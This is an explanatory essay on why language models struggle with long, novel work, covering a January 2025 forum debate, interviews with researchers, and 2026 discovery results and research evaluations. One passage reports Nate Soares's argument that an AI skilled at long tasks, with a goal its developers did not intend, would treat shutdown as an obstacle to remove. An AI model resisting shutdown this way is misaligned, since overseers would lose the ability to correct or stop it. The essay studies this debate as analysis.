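# Whether AI limits on novel work reflect missing agency skills or narrow training

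## What is the dispute, and how did it begin?

Large language models are programs trained on very large amounts of human writing to generate text and computer code. They solve many problems that would take a skilled person minutes or hours, but they have had more trouble with long projects, catching their own mistakes, and original work. Researchers disagree about why. The agency explanation is that models lack the general abilities a person needs to work alone towards a goal for a long time, such as planning or noticing that an approach has failed. The narrow-training explanation is that models practise mostly on tasks that resemble many solved examples. Novel work has no close solved example, so models may do poorly at it only because they lack practice. Some critics blame the learning method itself (the learning-method explanation). They doubt that present methods could produce the missing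 ability at an affordable cost, whatever data the models were trained on.

### From text prediction to agents

A language model is a mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers, called weights, which developers set in stages. During pretraining, the model receives a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of one). The training procedure then shifts the weights slightly to raise the probability of the token that actually follows. It does this to reduce the average of −log p, where p is the probability the model gave to the true next token. This quantity is close to zero when p is near 1 and grows large as p approaches 0. Over trillions of tokens, the model picks up grammar, facts and ways of solving common kinds of problems. But published text mostly records finished work, and much less often the wrong turns that came before it.

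Reinforcement learning (RL) comes afterwards. The model attempts tasks, a rule or a judge scores the attempts, and training adjusts the weights to make attempts like the high-scoring ones more likely. This works well for math problems with known answers and programs with automatic tests, because a computer can score the attempts. A proposal for a new line of research is a poor fit because its worth may take years to show.

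A chain of thought is the reasoning a model writes out before its final answer. Each token it writes becomes part of the input for the next one, so a longer chain gives the model more computation steps and a place to keep intermediate results. OpenAI applied RL to such chains to make o1, which it released in 2024, and others soon followed with their own "reasoning models". In the simplest version of this training, the score depends only on the final answer, so training strengthens whatever habits tend to lead to a right answer, including going back after a mistake.

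Developers turn a model into an agent by wrapping it in a scaffold, or harness, which is software that gives it tools, memory and a loop to act in. The scaffold sends the model a goal and a record of events so far. The model writes out a next action, such as a command to run, and the scaffold carries it out, adds the result to the record and calls the model again. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini describe agents of this kind in *Language agents reduce the risk of existential catastrophe*. Their agents call a language model repeatedly and store their goals as text that people can read. The model's weights normally stay fixed during the job, so the agent has to learn from the text in the model's input, an ability researchers call in-context learning.

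### The exchange of January 2025

The argument took a clear form in a comment thread on LessWrong, an online forum where many people concerned with AI risk write. In January 2025 snewman, a software engineer best known for the program that became Google Docs, posted there *What Indicators Should We Watch to Disambiguate AGI Timelines?* The post outlined a slow and a fast path to artificial general intelligence (AGI), which it defined as AI that can cost-effectively replace people in more than 95% of economic activity, and listed signs that would distinguish them.

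One commenter estimated a chance of about 20% that, within two years, AI would raise the productivity of an AI company's researchers as much as if its human staff worked ten times faster. Thane Ruthenis, who writes on AI alignment (the problem of getting AI systems to do what their developents intend), expected at most about a doubling. He argued that AI research is limited by computing power and by research taste, the judgement of which ideas deserve a large, expensive experiment. Tricks that work in small models often fail in large ones, so running more small experiments helps less than one might think. He also wrote that models had shown roughly zero improvement in research direction from GPT-3 through GPT-4 to o1.

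Daniel Kokotajlo, a forecaster who had left OpenAI the year before, disagreed strongly and asked which skills Ruthenis meant. Ruthenis warned that his answer would be vague and named four weaknesses.

- Innovation. Models could follow a new idea once somebody described it, even one that appeared after their training data ended. Yet no innovation had originated with a language model, Ruthenis wrote, and every attempt to build an "AI scientist" had produced worthless output.
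- Reliability. People stay dependable through a long job. Models did not, even inside scaffolds that pushed them to check their work, and he thought the gap was one of kind rather than degree.
- Non-templated problems, meaning those that no stored pattern nearly fits. Some users reported excellent code and mathematics from the same models that, according to others, failed at basic tasks.
- Little gain from more time. A person with more hours to spend on a hard problem gets much further with it. For models, o1 included, the extra time bought far less.

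Ruthenis suspected that all four stemmed from a single missing quality, self-steering. He thought that models retrieve the most similar stored problem and fill in its details, whereas people build a picture of the actual problem and correct it as they go. He called this mechanism speculative and said that the next models could well prove him wrong.

Kokotajlo's reply was a mixed position, and he was more confident in some parts than others. He treated poor reliability and the small gain from extra time as two cases of one deficiency, a lack of agency skills, which he defined as "skills useful for operating autonomously for long periods in pursuit of goals". He said that current AIs lacked such skills, and gave planning, noticing when one is stuck, and in-context learning as examples. This lack could contribute to both weaknesses, because an agent that cannot tell when it is stuck will leave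 its errors in place and spend extra hours on an approach that has already failed.

He guessed that innovation requires a long stretch of intellectual work, which a system that cannot operate alone for long never completes. If so, the absence of discoveries need not mean that AI systems have a special lack of creativity. He began to explain the difficulty with non-templated problems the same way, but withdrew that explanation mid-sentence. He said there was "a very easy separate explanation", which was that models had trained less on such problems, and that people also do better at things they have done a lot.

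Kokotajlo applied the agency explanation to three of the weaknesses, one of them tentatively, and the narrow-training explanation to the fourth. Ruthenis replied that he expected the same variable or variables to govern the whole list, which was why he had called it a cluster. Kokotajlo's division also seems too sharp, because an innovation is about as far from a template as a problem can get. If narrow training explains failure on unfamiliar problems, it ought to explain some of the failure to innovate as well.

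Kokotajlo put more weight on another point, about the claim of zero progress. He argued that an ability can improve steadily and still look like no progress until it comes near the human level. Suppose that GPT-2 was four standard deviations worse than the average person at innovation, reliability and the rest, GPT-3 three worse, GPT-4 two and o1 one. If these abilities follow a bell curve among people, GPT-2 would have outdone about one person in 30,000 and o1 about one in six, an enormous advance. But people below the average rarely make scientific discoveries, so anyone who measured progress by counting discoveries would have recorded zero for every model. Kokotajlo said the world would then look just as it did, with Ruthenis seeing no novel innovations and his friends finding o1 of no use for coding without templates.

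The numbers are invented and show only that models could improve steadily without making any discoveries. Kokotajlo's evidence that models were in fact improving was that scores on nearly all benchmarks had risen fast. He gave particular weight to the benchmarks of METR, a research organisation that had spent years of staff time trying to measure how well models work autonomously. By his reading, the best public models roughly matched professionals on tasks of about an hour in METR's RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks, but did worse than a competent person on three-hour tasks. He compared the situation to an epidemic. If every country that tests for a disease finds a small but exponentially growing number of infections, people in a country without tests should assume that the disease is spreading there too, even if they know nobody who is ill.

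The comparison works only if the untested skills resemble the tested ones, and there is some reason to doubt that they do. *What Indicators Should We Watch to Disambiguate AGI Timelines?* points out that evaluators test AI on self-contained tasks with objective answers because those are the easiest to score. They are also the easiest to train on. Kokotajlo himself had remarked that models were unusually good at coding because companies had tried harder to train them for it and the feedback came faster. Rising scores on such tasks are therefore weaker evidence of research taste than they would be if benchmarks sampled skills at random. Ruthenis made a version of this objection, arguing that RL had given the models more patterns for acting like an agent, and that the resulting gains on agency benchmarks hid a remaining limit. He and Kokotajlo then exchanged proposals for tests but did not settle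 the matter.

### What hangs on the answer

The dispute matters for forecasts because the explanations differ on whether more agent training would remove the limits. If several of the limits come from missing agency skills, practice at long tasks should ease them together, and developers can already use RL to provide that practice. If they come from narrow training, each kind of work may need its own practice, and nobody can supply the correct answers for original research. More of the same training looks even less promising if the fault is in the learning method. According to a comment on *Thane Ruthenis's Shortform*, his page of brief posts, an RL loop with enough computing power looks as if it should be able to solve a problem that requires new concepts, but a random generator of proofs would also prove anything eventually, so a method is useful only if it can get there in a feasible number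 of steps.

Much of the disagreement over timelines is about how much of a researcher's work AI will remain unable to do. For the slow scenario, snewman used Amdahl's law, a rule from computing. If AI speeds up a share p of a job by a factor of s, the whole job speeds up by a factor of 1/((1 − p) + p/s), which can never exceed 1/(1 − p) however large s becomes. If AI can't help with half of a researcher's work, it can at most double the researcher's pace. A tenfold gain requires AI to take over at least nine-tenths of the work. In the slow scenario, progress is limited to self-contained problems, agents are bad at moving between subtasks and revising their plans, and AI only doubles the pace of the people looking for the next breakthrough. The fast scenario assumes that the training methods behind reasoning models will also work on tasks without clear right and wrong answers.

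Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) argues that if AI automated AI research, each improvement could help produce the next, fast enough to overcome diminishing returns. The systems of early 2025 still had difficulty with longer and less well-defined tasks. Ruthenis and Kokotajlo disagreed about whether more training of the same kind would fix this.

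The worry for alignment is that an AI that gains the missing ability may also come to want things. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which is concerned with the dangers of advanced AI, had argued for this link in a forum post under the username So8res (2023), *Ability to solve long-horizon tasks correlates with wanting things*. Long tasks in the real world keep running into unforeseen obstacles. An agent that switched to a new target at each obstacle would seldom reach its original one, so to succeed it must keep returning to the same target. Soares calls that behaviour wanting "in the behaviorist sense", and makes no claim about what goes on inside the machine.

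Soares had argued in an earlier comment, which other participants quoted, that a system could not feasibly avoid this by working out a complete plan in advance. A full plan for a programme of biological experiments, for example, would need a branch for every possible result, including the rethinking that each surprising result requires, and would soon grow too large to write down. The feasible course is to keep a reasoner running that interprets the results as they arrive, which means the reasoner is steering the programme.

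Soares added that the target need not be the one that developers trained for. Evolution selected humans for passing on their genes, but humans came to want good food and the admiration of friends, and then invented birth control. An AI that was very good at removing obstacles and had a goal its developers did not intend would treat an attempt to shut it down as another obstacle. He called the post vague and said he offered little argument for parts of it.

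If the argument is sound, developers who fixed the weaknesses by training general agency skills would also strengthen this goal-directed behaviour. Filling gaps in the training data one field at a time might carry less of that risk, but would be unlikely to avoid it entirely if the new data consisted of long projects.

Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, objected in the replies to *Ability to solve long-horizon tasks correlates with wanting* that the argument relies on two meanings of "want". A language model asked how to achieve some result will propose ways round the obstacles, and if connected to tools, it may carry them out. By Soares's definition such a system already wants the result, but its user can make it want something else by changing the prompt. Christiano argued that the case for AI risk depends on people being unable to control or test what a system wants, and that success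 at long tasks does not establish this. One defender of Soares replied that the definition of wanting should not include the inability to control a system. Wanting could grow with skill at long tasks, and how visible and controllable the wants would be was a separate question. A readable chain of thought might help there. Another participant noted that much depends on where one draws the boundary of the system, since a model with no goals of its own may behave very much as if it had one when combined with a scaffold that keeps asking it for the next step towards a target.

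## What does each explanation claim, and can more than one be true?

Suppose a factory owner asks an AI agent to find out why her temperature sensors drift in cold weather. The agent tries a software correction, which fails, and then spends two days on variations of it. According to the agency explanation, the agent lacked the general skill of noticing that an approach has failed. According to the narrow-training explanation, it had practised on many software bugs but hardly any faulty sensors. According to the learning-method explanation, the agent learned almost nothing from two days of failure that would have taught a person a good deal about sensors.

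All three accounts could be true of the same agent. They disagree mostly about what would cure it, and at what price.

### The agency explanation

The missing-skills explanation is that certain general agency skills exist, that models have too little of them, and that supplying them would improve long and novel work even in fields where the model had no training. The last part matters most. If a model that had learned to plan software projects had to learn planning again for chemistry, "planning" would be a name for many separate skills, and this explanation would be hard to tell from the narrow-training one.

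The podcast host Dwarkesh Patel describes the supposed mechanism, which he calls the big research bet of the AI companies, in *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job* (2026). The companies build RL environments, which are simulated workplaces that set a task and score the result, and train a model on millions of tasks across thousands of them. The subject matter varies, but errors and ambiguity turn up in every environment. Habits for coping with errors therefore earn reward everywhere, so training should strengthen them more than a trick that works in only one environment. The companies hope to produce a model that can make progress on an open-ended task for weeks.

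Models can already notice dead ends on a small scale, which is an agency skill by Kokotajlo's definition. In *Richard Sutton* (2025), an interview with one of the founders of reinforcement learning, Patel points out that a model working on a mathematics problem will write that its approach is wrong and try another. But such an attempt fits inside one chain of thought, and it remains unclear whether models can do the same over a project of several weeks.

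Models probably don't lack persistence, since a scaffold can keep a model working on a task indefinitely by calling it again. Participants in one online discussion observed that models often get stuck in loops, trying increasingly hopeless things, and said models lack discernment, the judgement of which attempts deserve further effort. People sometimes exercise this judgement through slow, explicit analysis, which a scaffold can imitate. With experience, people also compress many such analyses into quick intuitions, and a model with fixed weights has no obvious way to do that. If discernment comes mainly from experience on the job, the agency explanation becomes harder to separate from the learning-method one.

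AI companies' spending fits poorly with the agency explanation. In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, Patel (2025) observed that a supply chain of firms builds environments to teach models how to navigate a browser or write financial models in Excel, whereas people don't rehearse every program they may need. If varied practice were about to produce a general worker, Patel argued, companies would have little reason to drill models in making a consultant's slides. He considered the reply that it is cheaper to teach a common skill once, during training, than again for every customer. He accepted this for browsers and terminals but thought that most jobs depend on knowledge specific to one company. His argument is good evidence of what the companies expected in the near term, but weaker evidence of what varied practice can do, because a company that expected general skills within two years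 would still want to sell spreadsheet skills in the meantime.

### The narrow-training explanation

On the narrow-training explanation, a model's success at a task depends mostly on how much it has practised similar tasks. If so, we don't need to suppose that it lacks a general ability to explain its failures on novel work.

In *The data black hole at the center of AI* (2026), Patel explains how RL could leave a model this narrow. RL can only reinforce a solution that the model already has some chance of producing, so companies also pay experts for worked examples. Patel says that each skill takes at least hundreds of experts, and that the suppliers of this data advertise for people to convert old documents into polished Word files.

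Patel also argued that data must be the main driver of progress because weaker developers catch up so quickly. Epoch, a research group that tracks AI progress, had reported that open models were only four months behind the best closed ones. Anyone can collect a public model's answers and train on them, but nobody can copy its developer's private training tricks that way. His conclusion seems reasonable, but we still can't tell whether the data carry narrow patterns or general habits, because a good model's answers contain both.

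Computer use, meaning the operation of ordinary websites and programs, is a more telling case. It is easy to check the result, such as whether an order was placed, but Patel found progress much slower than in coding. He argues that fast progress also requires a task to be "grindable", meaning that developers can run thousands of attempts in parallel on identical copies. They can copy a software project a thousand times, but Amazon would detect and block a thousand agents going through its checkout. Companies can build replicas of popular websites, but this takes a lot of labour. A general shortage of agency skills would not explain why computer use lags behind coding, because a coding project needs planning and recovery from error at least as much as shopping does. Patel also mentions other possible causes, including a shortage of good visual data in pretraining, so the case is only suggestive.

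Ruthenis made the boldest version of the argument in *A Bear Case* (2025), an essay on why he expected language models to fall short of AGI. He argued that a model's ability varies even within a subject, so it may do one task superbly and fail at a very similar one, even where any person who could do the first could do the other. This was his reply to people who defend models by saying that humans have weak subjects too. He thought a model is competent only at problems whose solutions appear in its training data and at a small range of similar problems around each one. Models look more general than that, in his view, because people have a poor idea of what the data contain.

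Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, disputes the premise. Dwarkesh Patel asked him in the interview *Dario Amodei* (2026) whether reinforcement learning was supposed to teach a model skills or how to learn. According to Zvi Mowshowitz's *On Dwarkesh Patel's 2026 Podcast With Dario Amodei*, Patel also argued that if models need checkable tasks, they aren't general, and Amodei replied that he sees plenty of generalisation from such tasks to others. Mowshowitz mostly agreed, adding that models often work well on tasks they weren't trained on, though not as well as on those they were.

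The explanation is also hard to test, because hardly anyone can say how close a given problem is to something in the training data. A supporter can attribute any success to an unnoticed example in the data and any failure to the lack of one. Sutton complained to Patel that language models are a poor way to do science because nobody really knows what information they have already received. Until someone measures distance from the training data independently of the model's score, saying that a model failed because the task was unfamiliar adds little to saying that it failed.

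### The learning-method explanation

On this view, the problem is that current methods produce too little general ability from a given amount of practice. This can be true even if progress continues. In June 2026, one defender of the view wrote that they regretted the word "plateau" and compared language models to chess programs, where each version decisively beats the last but has no prospect of taking over the world.

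Ruthenis bases his form of the claim on a contrast between fitting a stored template and building a model of the actual problem. He compared the two to ways of colouring in the area inside a curved outline. Someone with a pencil can just do it, while someone with a box of paper cut-outs has to assemble a collage. The collage can get as close to the outline as the collection allows, but a more intricate outline requires a much bigger box. Ruthenis granted that with enough templates an AI model would become as reliable as a person, but he objected to the cost, which he called ruinous. He suspected that returns might already have run out at around the level of GPT-4.

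Ruthenis applied the same idea to agency. He thought a person works out how to proceed in a given situation and can keep adjusting for as long as the job lasts. A model, in his view, retrieves the best fit from a stock of "agency templates", and RL only adds to that stock, so the model can stay effective only for as long as its templates allow. He had expected reasoning models to find a simple procedure for productive thought of any length. Instead, he saw a fixed reasoning horizon, which OpenAI had to extend by training a larger successor. He predicted the same for agents. Their horizons would lengthen, but only with steeply increasing amounts of computing power, and they would never acquire the "compact generator", a short general procedure that works in any domain and for any length of time.

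Suppose each doubling of task length requires ten times as much computing power for training, a figure invented for illustration. Going from one-hour tasks to thousand-hour projects takes about ten doublings, so it would require ten billion times the computing power. A model that had the compact procedure would need no extra training, only more time to run.

Kokotajlo asked whether the contrast was sharp or a matter of degree. If it was a matter of degree, why would o1 be no further along than GPT-3? If it was sharp, what in a language model's design or training prevents it from thinking in the better way? OpenAI had trained o1 in a way that should reward any skill useful for solving mathematics problems, and building an accurate picture of the problem is surely one, so why wouldn't the model learn it? He also doubted that people stay on target for arbitrarily long. Ruthenis answered that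 he was not sure. He suggested that pretraining might make a model rely so heavily on template-matching that the later training stage, which uses less compute, cannot undo it, or that the architecture might be the cause.

That is weak support for the word "never". Sutton's remarks to Patel offer a better defence, although he was discussing something else. Gradient descent, the procedure that adjusts a model's weights, finds a solution to the problems it meets in training. If there are several solutions, nothing in the procedure favours the one that will carry over to new problems. When models do generalise well, Sutton thinks it is because researchers kept changing things until they did. So a training run could miss the better way of thinking if templates already earned nearly all the reward. But this also suggests that developers could address the problem by training on tasks so long and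 varied that only the better way of thinking would earn much reward, which is roughly what the companies hope will work.

Sutton mainly objected that language models have no goals, and he regards having a goal as the essence of intelligence. He argued that predicting the next token doesn't change anything in the world, and that without a goal no answer is better than another, so a model in use has nothing to learn from. Patel replied that a model that won a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad surely had the goal of getting problems right. Sutton agreed that a system could have the goal of finding a proof, but he thought mathematics was a special case, because a proof follows from its assumptions by computation, while the consequences of acting in the physical world have to be learned from experience.

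The objection about goals applies more to pretraining than to agents trained with RL to achieve results. Sutton's point about the size of the world still holds. Nobody can teach an agent in advance about the particular clients, colleagues and equipment it will encounter, so it must keep learning after its developers finish training it.

### What present methods might lack

The best-known variant of the learning-method explanation is Patel's. He argues that a language model does not improve at a job by doing it, at least not in the way an employee does. In 2025 he wrote that he had spent over a hundred hours trying to get models to help with his podcast, on tasks such as tidying transcripts and picking out clips. He rated the results five out of ten, but the score troubled him less than the models' failure to improve with practice.

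Patel gives a better example in his December 2025 essay. A biologist told an AI researcher that part of her work was to look at slides and decide whether a dot was a macrophage (a kind of immune cell) or only looked like one. The researcher replied that this was a textbook problem and that it would be easy to train a model for it. Patel thought this answer missed what makes people valuable. A new colleague can learn such a task from a few corrections. Every job contains a hundred such tasks, and they change from day to day, so nobody can afford to build a separate training pipeline for each one, down to the way a particular laboratory prepares its slides.

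In *The data black hole at the center of AI*, Patel estimates that a person takes in about 200 million tokens of language between birth and adulthood, while the leading models train on tens to hundreds of trillions, at least 50,000 times as many.

Patel himself gives the optimists' answer in *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job*. On this view, training is a one-time cost that the developer spreads over billions of uses, so its wastefulness may not matter. The model's ability to learn within a session, from the text it is given, is what matters, and it has been improving. If an employee needs six months to become useful, perhaps six months of records will one day fit into the context window, the amount of text a model can take in at once. Mowshowitz reports that Amodei took a similar line, expecting such learning to fall between a person's short-term and long-term learning.

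Another variant casts doubt on that hope. A commenter on *A Bear Case*, also a pessimist about language models, attributed the trouble to large amounts of interlocking detail that exist nowhere on the internet. Anyone who builds a company or a large piece of software learns hundreds of facts about who is who, what depends on what, and why an obvious improvement won't work. A model must hold all of these in its context window, and the commenter expected models to struggle more as the facts grew more numerous and entangled. People absorb such detail more slowly than models in the first few minutes, but over weeks and months there is no obvious limit to how much they can learn.

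The commenter proposed a way of sorting long tasks. Suppose Alice is halfway through a job and her employer replaces her with Bob, a clever stranger. If Bob could carry on after a brief look at her notes, the job is long but not deeply entangled, and future models might well manage it. Ruthenis thought this was equivalent to his own account. He added that a job which looks clean in hindsight may not look clean to the person doing it, who has to decide at each step what to keep and what to forget. One participant replied that the jobs Bob could take over might be enough to speed up AI research considerably. That seems a fair point about forecasts, but it doesn't affect the diagnosis.

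Another variant appeals to evolution. Few complete examples of work towards a distant goal appear in the texts that models are trained on or in a single human life. According to a comment in another forum discussion, people can still pursue such goals because evolution, over a vast number of lives, gave them an instinctive grasp of how to do it. A model starts without that instinct and has to reconstruct it from fragments of text.

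Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI who now runs Safe Superintelligence, gave a reason to doubt this in *Ilya Sutskever* (2025), another of Patel's interviews. A teenager learns to drive in about ten hours, and evolution could explain that, because our ancestors needed good eyesight for millions of years. But they never needed algebra or programming, and people still learn these reliably, from far less data than a model needs. That suggests people are better learners in general, whatever specific knowledge they inherit.

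But Sutskever also described a man who lost his emotions through brain damage. The man remained articulate and could still solve puzzles, but he took hours to choose his socks and made terrible financial decisions. Sutskever guessed that emotions serve partly as a value function, which in RL is an estimate, made during a task, of how well it will turn out. A chess player who loses a piece knows at once that something went wrong, whereas in the simplest RL a model learns nothing until the final score arrives. So evolution may have given people little knowledge of long projects but still given them a sense of whether one is going badly, which is close to the discernment that models seem to lack. Sutskever added that anything a developer can do with a value function is also possible without one, only more slowly, so this argument too is about efficiency.

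### Can they all be true?

Both explanations can be true, because the agency explanation is about which skills a model lacks now and the narrow-training explanation is about why it lacks them. Similarly, a sailor's gums bleed because he lacks vitamin C, and he lacks it because of his diet. A model may be unable to tell when it is stuck because its training text mostly recorded finished work and its RL tasks were mostly short. Kokotajlo therefore did not need to divide the four weaknesses between the two explanations.

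The learning-method explanation is that AI systems turn practice into skill inefficiently (a doctor might find that the sailor absorbs vitamin C badly). It can be true along with the others. If it is, narrow data does more harm, because an inefficient learner needs more examples of everything.

Sutskever's comparison of two students, in his interview with Patel, shows how the explanations combine. One student decides to become the best competitive programmer in the world, practises for 10,000 hours and memorises every technique. The other finds the contests fun, practises for 100 hours and also does very well. Patel thought the second student would have the better career, and Sutskever agreed. Sutskever said that models are like the first student, only more so, because companies gather every existing competition problem and then generate variations on them. He suspected that developers also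 choose training tasks partly to improve results on the tests they plan to publicise. This would help explain why models that excel on tests can still alternate between two bugs, reintroducing each one as they fix the other.

So far this is the narrow-training explanation. But when Patel asked what the successful student had been doing before those 100 hours, Sutskever answered that such people simply have "it". Less drilling would not turn a model into that student, and a model with only 100 hours of practice would presumably just be a worse programmer. Narrow training explains why the skill in the analogy doesn't spread, but a weak learning method is also needed to explain why the model required so much drilling. Sutskever regards the weak generalisation as the more fundamental problem.

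The explanations come into real conflict over how to fix the problem. Developers can cheaply train a model on long software projects, but the explanations imply different answers about whether it would then do better in a biology laboratory. Experiments are needed to show how far skills transfer from one field to another.

### Absent, unused or tied to familiar fields

"The model lacks the skill" is ambiguous. The agent that spent two days on one correction may have been unable, under any instructions, to recognize that its approach had failed. It may have been able to recognize this, and would have if instructed to stop and reconsider after three failures. Or it may reliably abandon a failing approach when debugging a web application, but not when working with sensors. The owner sees the same two wasted days in each case, but the remedies differ. An absent skill calls for new training, an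 unused one for better prompts or a better scaffold, and a skill tied to certain fields for practice in more of them.

Ruthenis wrote in *A Bear Case* that language models lack agency skills. People had built ever more elaborate scaffolds, he said, with almost no improvement. He argued that if models had even a rudimentary capacity for real autonomy, it would have shown in early 2023 with AutoGPT, a crude scaffold that let a model set its own next steps. He added that telling models to think step by step had raised their reasoning scores almost as soon as people tried it, but no comparable phrase had turned a model into a competent agent.

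A commenter replied that reasoning was an example of the opposite. Telling a model to think step by step produced short chains of reasoning. Long, searching chains, in which a dead end steers the model away from similar ones, appeared only after companies had used RL on checkable problems. Researchers then found that about a thousand worked examples could bring out this ability in a model. That is very little data for learning it from scratch, so the model probably had most of the ability already. Before those examples existed, prompting alone would have suggested that the ability was missing. On this reading, a failure to get agency by prompting, as with AutoGPT, is weak evidence that the model lacks it.

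Evidence from 2026 gives the commenter some support. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* reports a larger "scaffolding overhang" on very large software tasks than its author had previously believed. This means that existing models could do noticeably better with better software around them, so some of the ability to do very long work was present but unused. However, the title specifies easy-to-verify tasks, and companies have trained models most on software tasks with easily checked results. The same evidence is also compatible with a skill that works only on familiar kinds of tasks.

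### Where the disputants stood in late 2026

In 2025, Ruthenis was about 80% confident in his overall view. He expected language models to be useful tools throughout the economy by the 2030s but not autonomous workers, and he thought AGI would come from a different approach, probably within five to fifteen years. The one explicit exception in *A Bear Case* is AI solving mathematics. He wrote that he did not know how to estimate the consequences, and that such a result might invalidate the rest of his predictions.

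Kokotajlo still expects superintelligence in 2027, which leaves little time to develop a missing ability if doing so would take a decade of research. According to Patel's introduction to *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (2026), a November conversation between Kokotajlo and the researcher Ege Erdil, Kokotajlo sees a more than 50% chance of an intelligence explosion that produces AIs more competent than any human expert before 2029, while Erdil puts the chance at around 20%.

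Patel is the one who changed his view. In December 2025 he considered the idea that clumsy, skill-by-skill RL would at least produce an automated AI researcher, and that millions of copies of it would then discover how to learn efficiently from experience. He found this very implausible because the researcher would itself lack learning abilities that children have, and he compared it to the old joke about the trader who loses money on every sale and plans to make it up in volume. Earlier in 2026 he would still have said that superintelligence was most of a decade away.

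By 13 November, Patel had changed his mind. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (2026), he wrote that AIs as good as the best human AI researchers were at most a couple of years away, and possibly a couple of months. He expected AIs to match the best experts in every field by 2030. He explained that he had been watching AI advance on tasks with checkable results and thinking about what that implied for AI research.

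Eleven days later, in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (2026), he repeated that models lack basic learning abilities and are less productive as a result, and he called it totally wrong to think that a system like GPT-6 could already automate all white-collar work. He still holds a version of the learning-method explanation, but he no longer thinks that it puts superintelligence far off. These positions are compatible if enough of AI research consists of work that a computer can check, because models that learn badly might then be able to find a better way of learning.

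## Which limits on novel work remain in late 2026?

In January 2025, Ruthenis wrote that no innovation had originated with a language model. By the summer of 2026 that claim was out of date, because models had disproved long-standing mathematical conjectures and found security flaws in software that millions of people use. Yet agents given an open research question, a generous budget and days to work on it were still writing papers that experts rejected outright.

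### What models have discovered

Announcements of AI discoveries are a poor guide to how much has changed, because few people announce their failures. METR's August 2026 note *How much has discovery accelerated?* instead plots public records of discoveries, whoever made them, and looks for a change of slope around January 2026. AI agents collected the data, and METR warns that mistakes probably remain.

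Security vulnerabilities rose most steeply. OpenSSL, software that encrypts much of the world's internet traffic, had six newly disclosed flaws in 2025 and 39 in 2026 by early August. AI systems found at least 18 of the 39. Many of the extra finds may matter little, since severe flaws increased less than minor ones. By one industry count, disclosed vulnerabilities rose 45% in the first half of 2026 over the previous six months, while vulnerabilities that attackers had used rose only 10%. Attackers may still exploit more of the disclosed flaws, since they often use one months or years after its disclosure.

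Progress in mathematics probably sped up too, though METR found this harder to measure. AI helped solve three problems from well-known lists in 2026. One was the Jacobian conjecture, which Alpöge and Anthropic's Claude Fable refuted with a counterexample in three or more dimensions. METR calls three solved problems weak evidence of a faster rate.

METR found no clear acceleration in optimisation, the search for faster or more efficient algorithms, even though AI systems had set a few of the records it examined. The seven long-running records included the time needed to train a small language model to a fixed standard and the playing strength of the chess program Stockfish.

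The best-known results are in mathematics. In May 2026, OpenAI published an AI-generated disproof of Erdős's unit-distance conjecture, which concerns how many pairs among a set of points in the plane can lie exactly one unit apart. OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* followed in August, with results from Astra, a model OpenAI had not yet released. OpenAI supplied proofs in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step of an argument. As SiliconANGLE (2026) explained, this removes the need to trust the model, but a mathematician must still confirm that the formal statement matches the original problem and judge whether the result matters. None of the ten results had been peer reviewed at that point.

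OpenAI also acknowledged that it had tried and failed to solve other major problems. eWeek's *OpenAI’s New Astra Model Made 10 Math Advances* criticized the company for not disclosing how many, and called for a test on a set of open problems chosen in advance, with every failure counted.

*FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) describes Epoch AI's benchmark of 68 problems posed by Paul Erdős that were still open in August 2026. Bloom, who maintains the main website on these problems, chose them from 652 for their interest and difficulty. An AI system must prove or disprove each conjecture in Lean, and has one attempt per problem, with a limit of $300 and three days. GPT-6 Astra, the released version of OpenAI's model, solved two of the 68 problems (3%). Epoch AI (2026) has since counted 17 of the problems as solved, but that total includes solutions by anyone, with or without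 AI.

Solving two of 68 problems is still remarkable, because no mathematician had solved either. It also shows that a model can produce a run of discoveries while failing at most of what it tries. A developer can run thousands of attempts, use Lean to discard the invalid proofs, and publish the rest.

Some of the discoveries needed little expert guidance. An Anthropic employee who is not a mathematician told Claude to "take a real stab" at the Riemann hypothesis and left the mathematical choices to the model. Axios' *AI is changing math* (2026) reports that the result was a major improvement on decades-old work. METR's note cautions that a simple prompt can hide the expertise that went into choosing the problem, training the model and verifying the answer. In a case like this, much of the work of choosing the problem has already been done. The University of Michigan's *Scientific Challenge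 Atlas*, a proposed registry of open problems for AI, notes that the Erdős problems come with the question, the form of the answer and the standard of proof already specified.

AI systems have had similar success with parts of AI research. Anthropic's automated weak-to-strong researcher uses a group of agents working in parallel to study how to train a strong model under the supervision of a weaker one. This matters for alignment because people may one day have to supervise systems more capable than themselves. Anthropic reported that the agents outperformed a limited human baseline. But in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) class this with the verifiable tasks, because each attempt can be scored by the performance of the resulting model. The agents therefore did not have to decide what would count as an improvement.

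### The shadow evaluations

Kirgis and colleagues tested how agents do without such a score. In what they call a shadow evaluation, they gave an agent the central question of a research paper that was not yet public, then asked the paper's authors to grade the result as they would a conference submission. The agent cannot find the answer online or remember it from training, and the graders have spent months on the same question.

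They used two papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. The Personas paper examined whether one can split a language model's "personality" into separate traits and control them by changing the model's weights. The TabPFN paper was about models that make predictions from tables of data, such as medical records. These models can become less accurate without warning when new data differ from the old. The task was to design an alarm that detects drops in accuracy but ignores harmless changes in the data.

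For each question, Claude Opus 4.8 had six days, $3,000 of credit for its own model calls, further credit for experiments, and web access. It ran in OpenClaw, a general-purpose scaffold, and could start subagents, monitor its spending and send drafts to AI reviewers.

The authors of the original papers rejected both results.

| Criterion | Personas | TabPFN |
|---|---|---|
| Quality | 2 of 4 | 1 of 4 |
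| Clarity | 1 of 4 | 2 of 4 |
| Significance | 2 of 4 | 2 of 4 |
| Originality | 3 of 4 | 2 of 4 |
| Overall | 2 of 6 | 1 of 6 |
| Reviewer's confidence | 4 of 5 | 5 of 5 |

Originality received the highest score on the Personas paper and tied for the highest on the other. The graders found the agents' opening hypotheses reasonable and similar to their own first ideas. This is limited evidence against the view that the agents failed because they lacked initial ideas. In both reviews, the graders also complained that the finished paper made no novel contribution, so whatever originality they saw did not amount to an answer.

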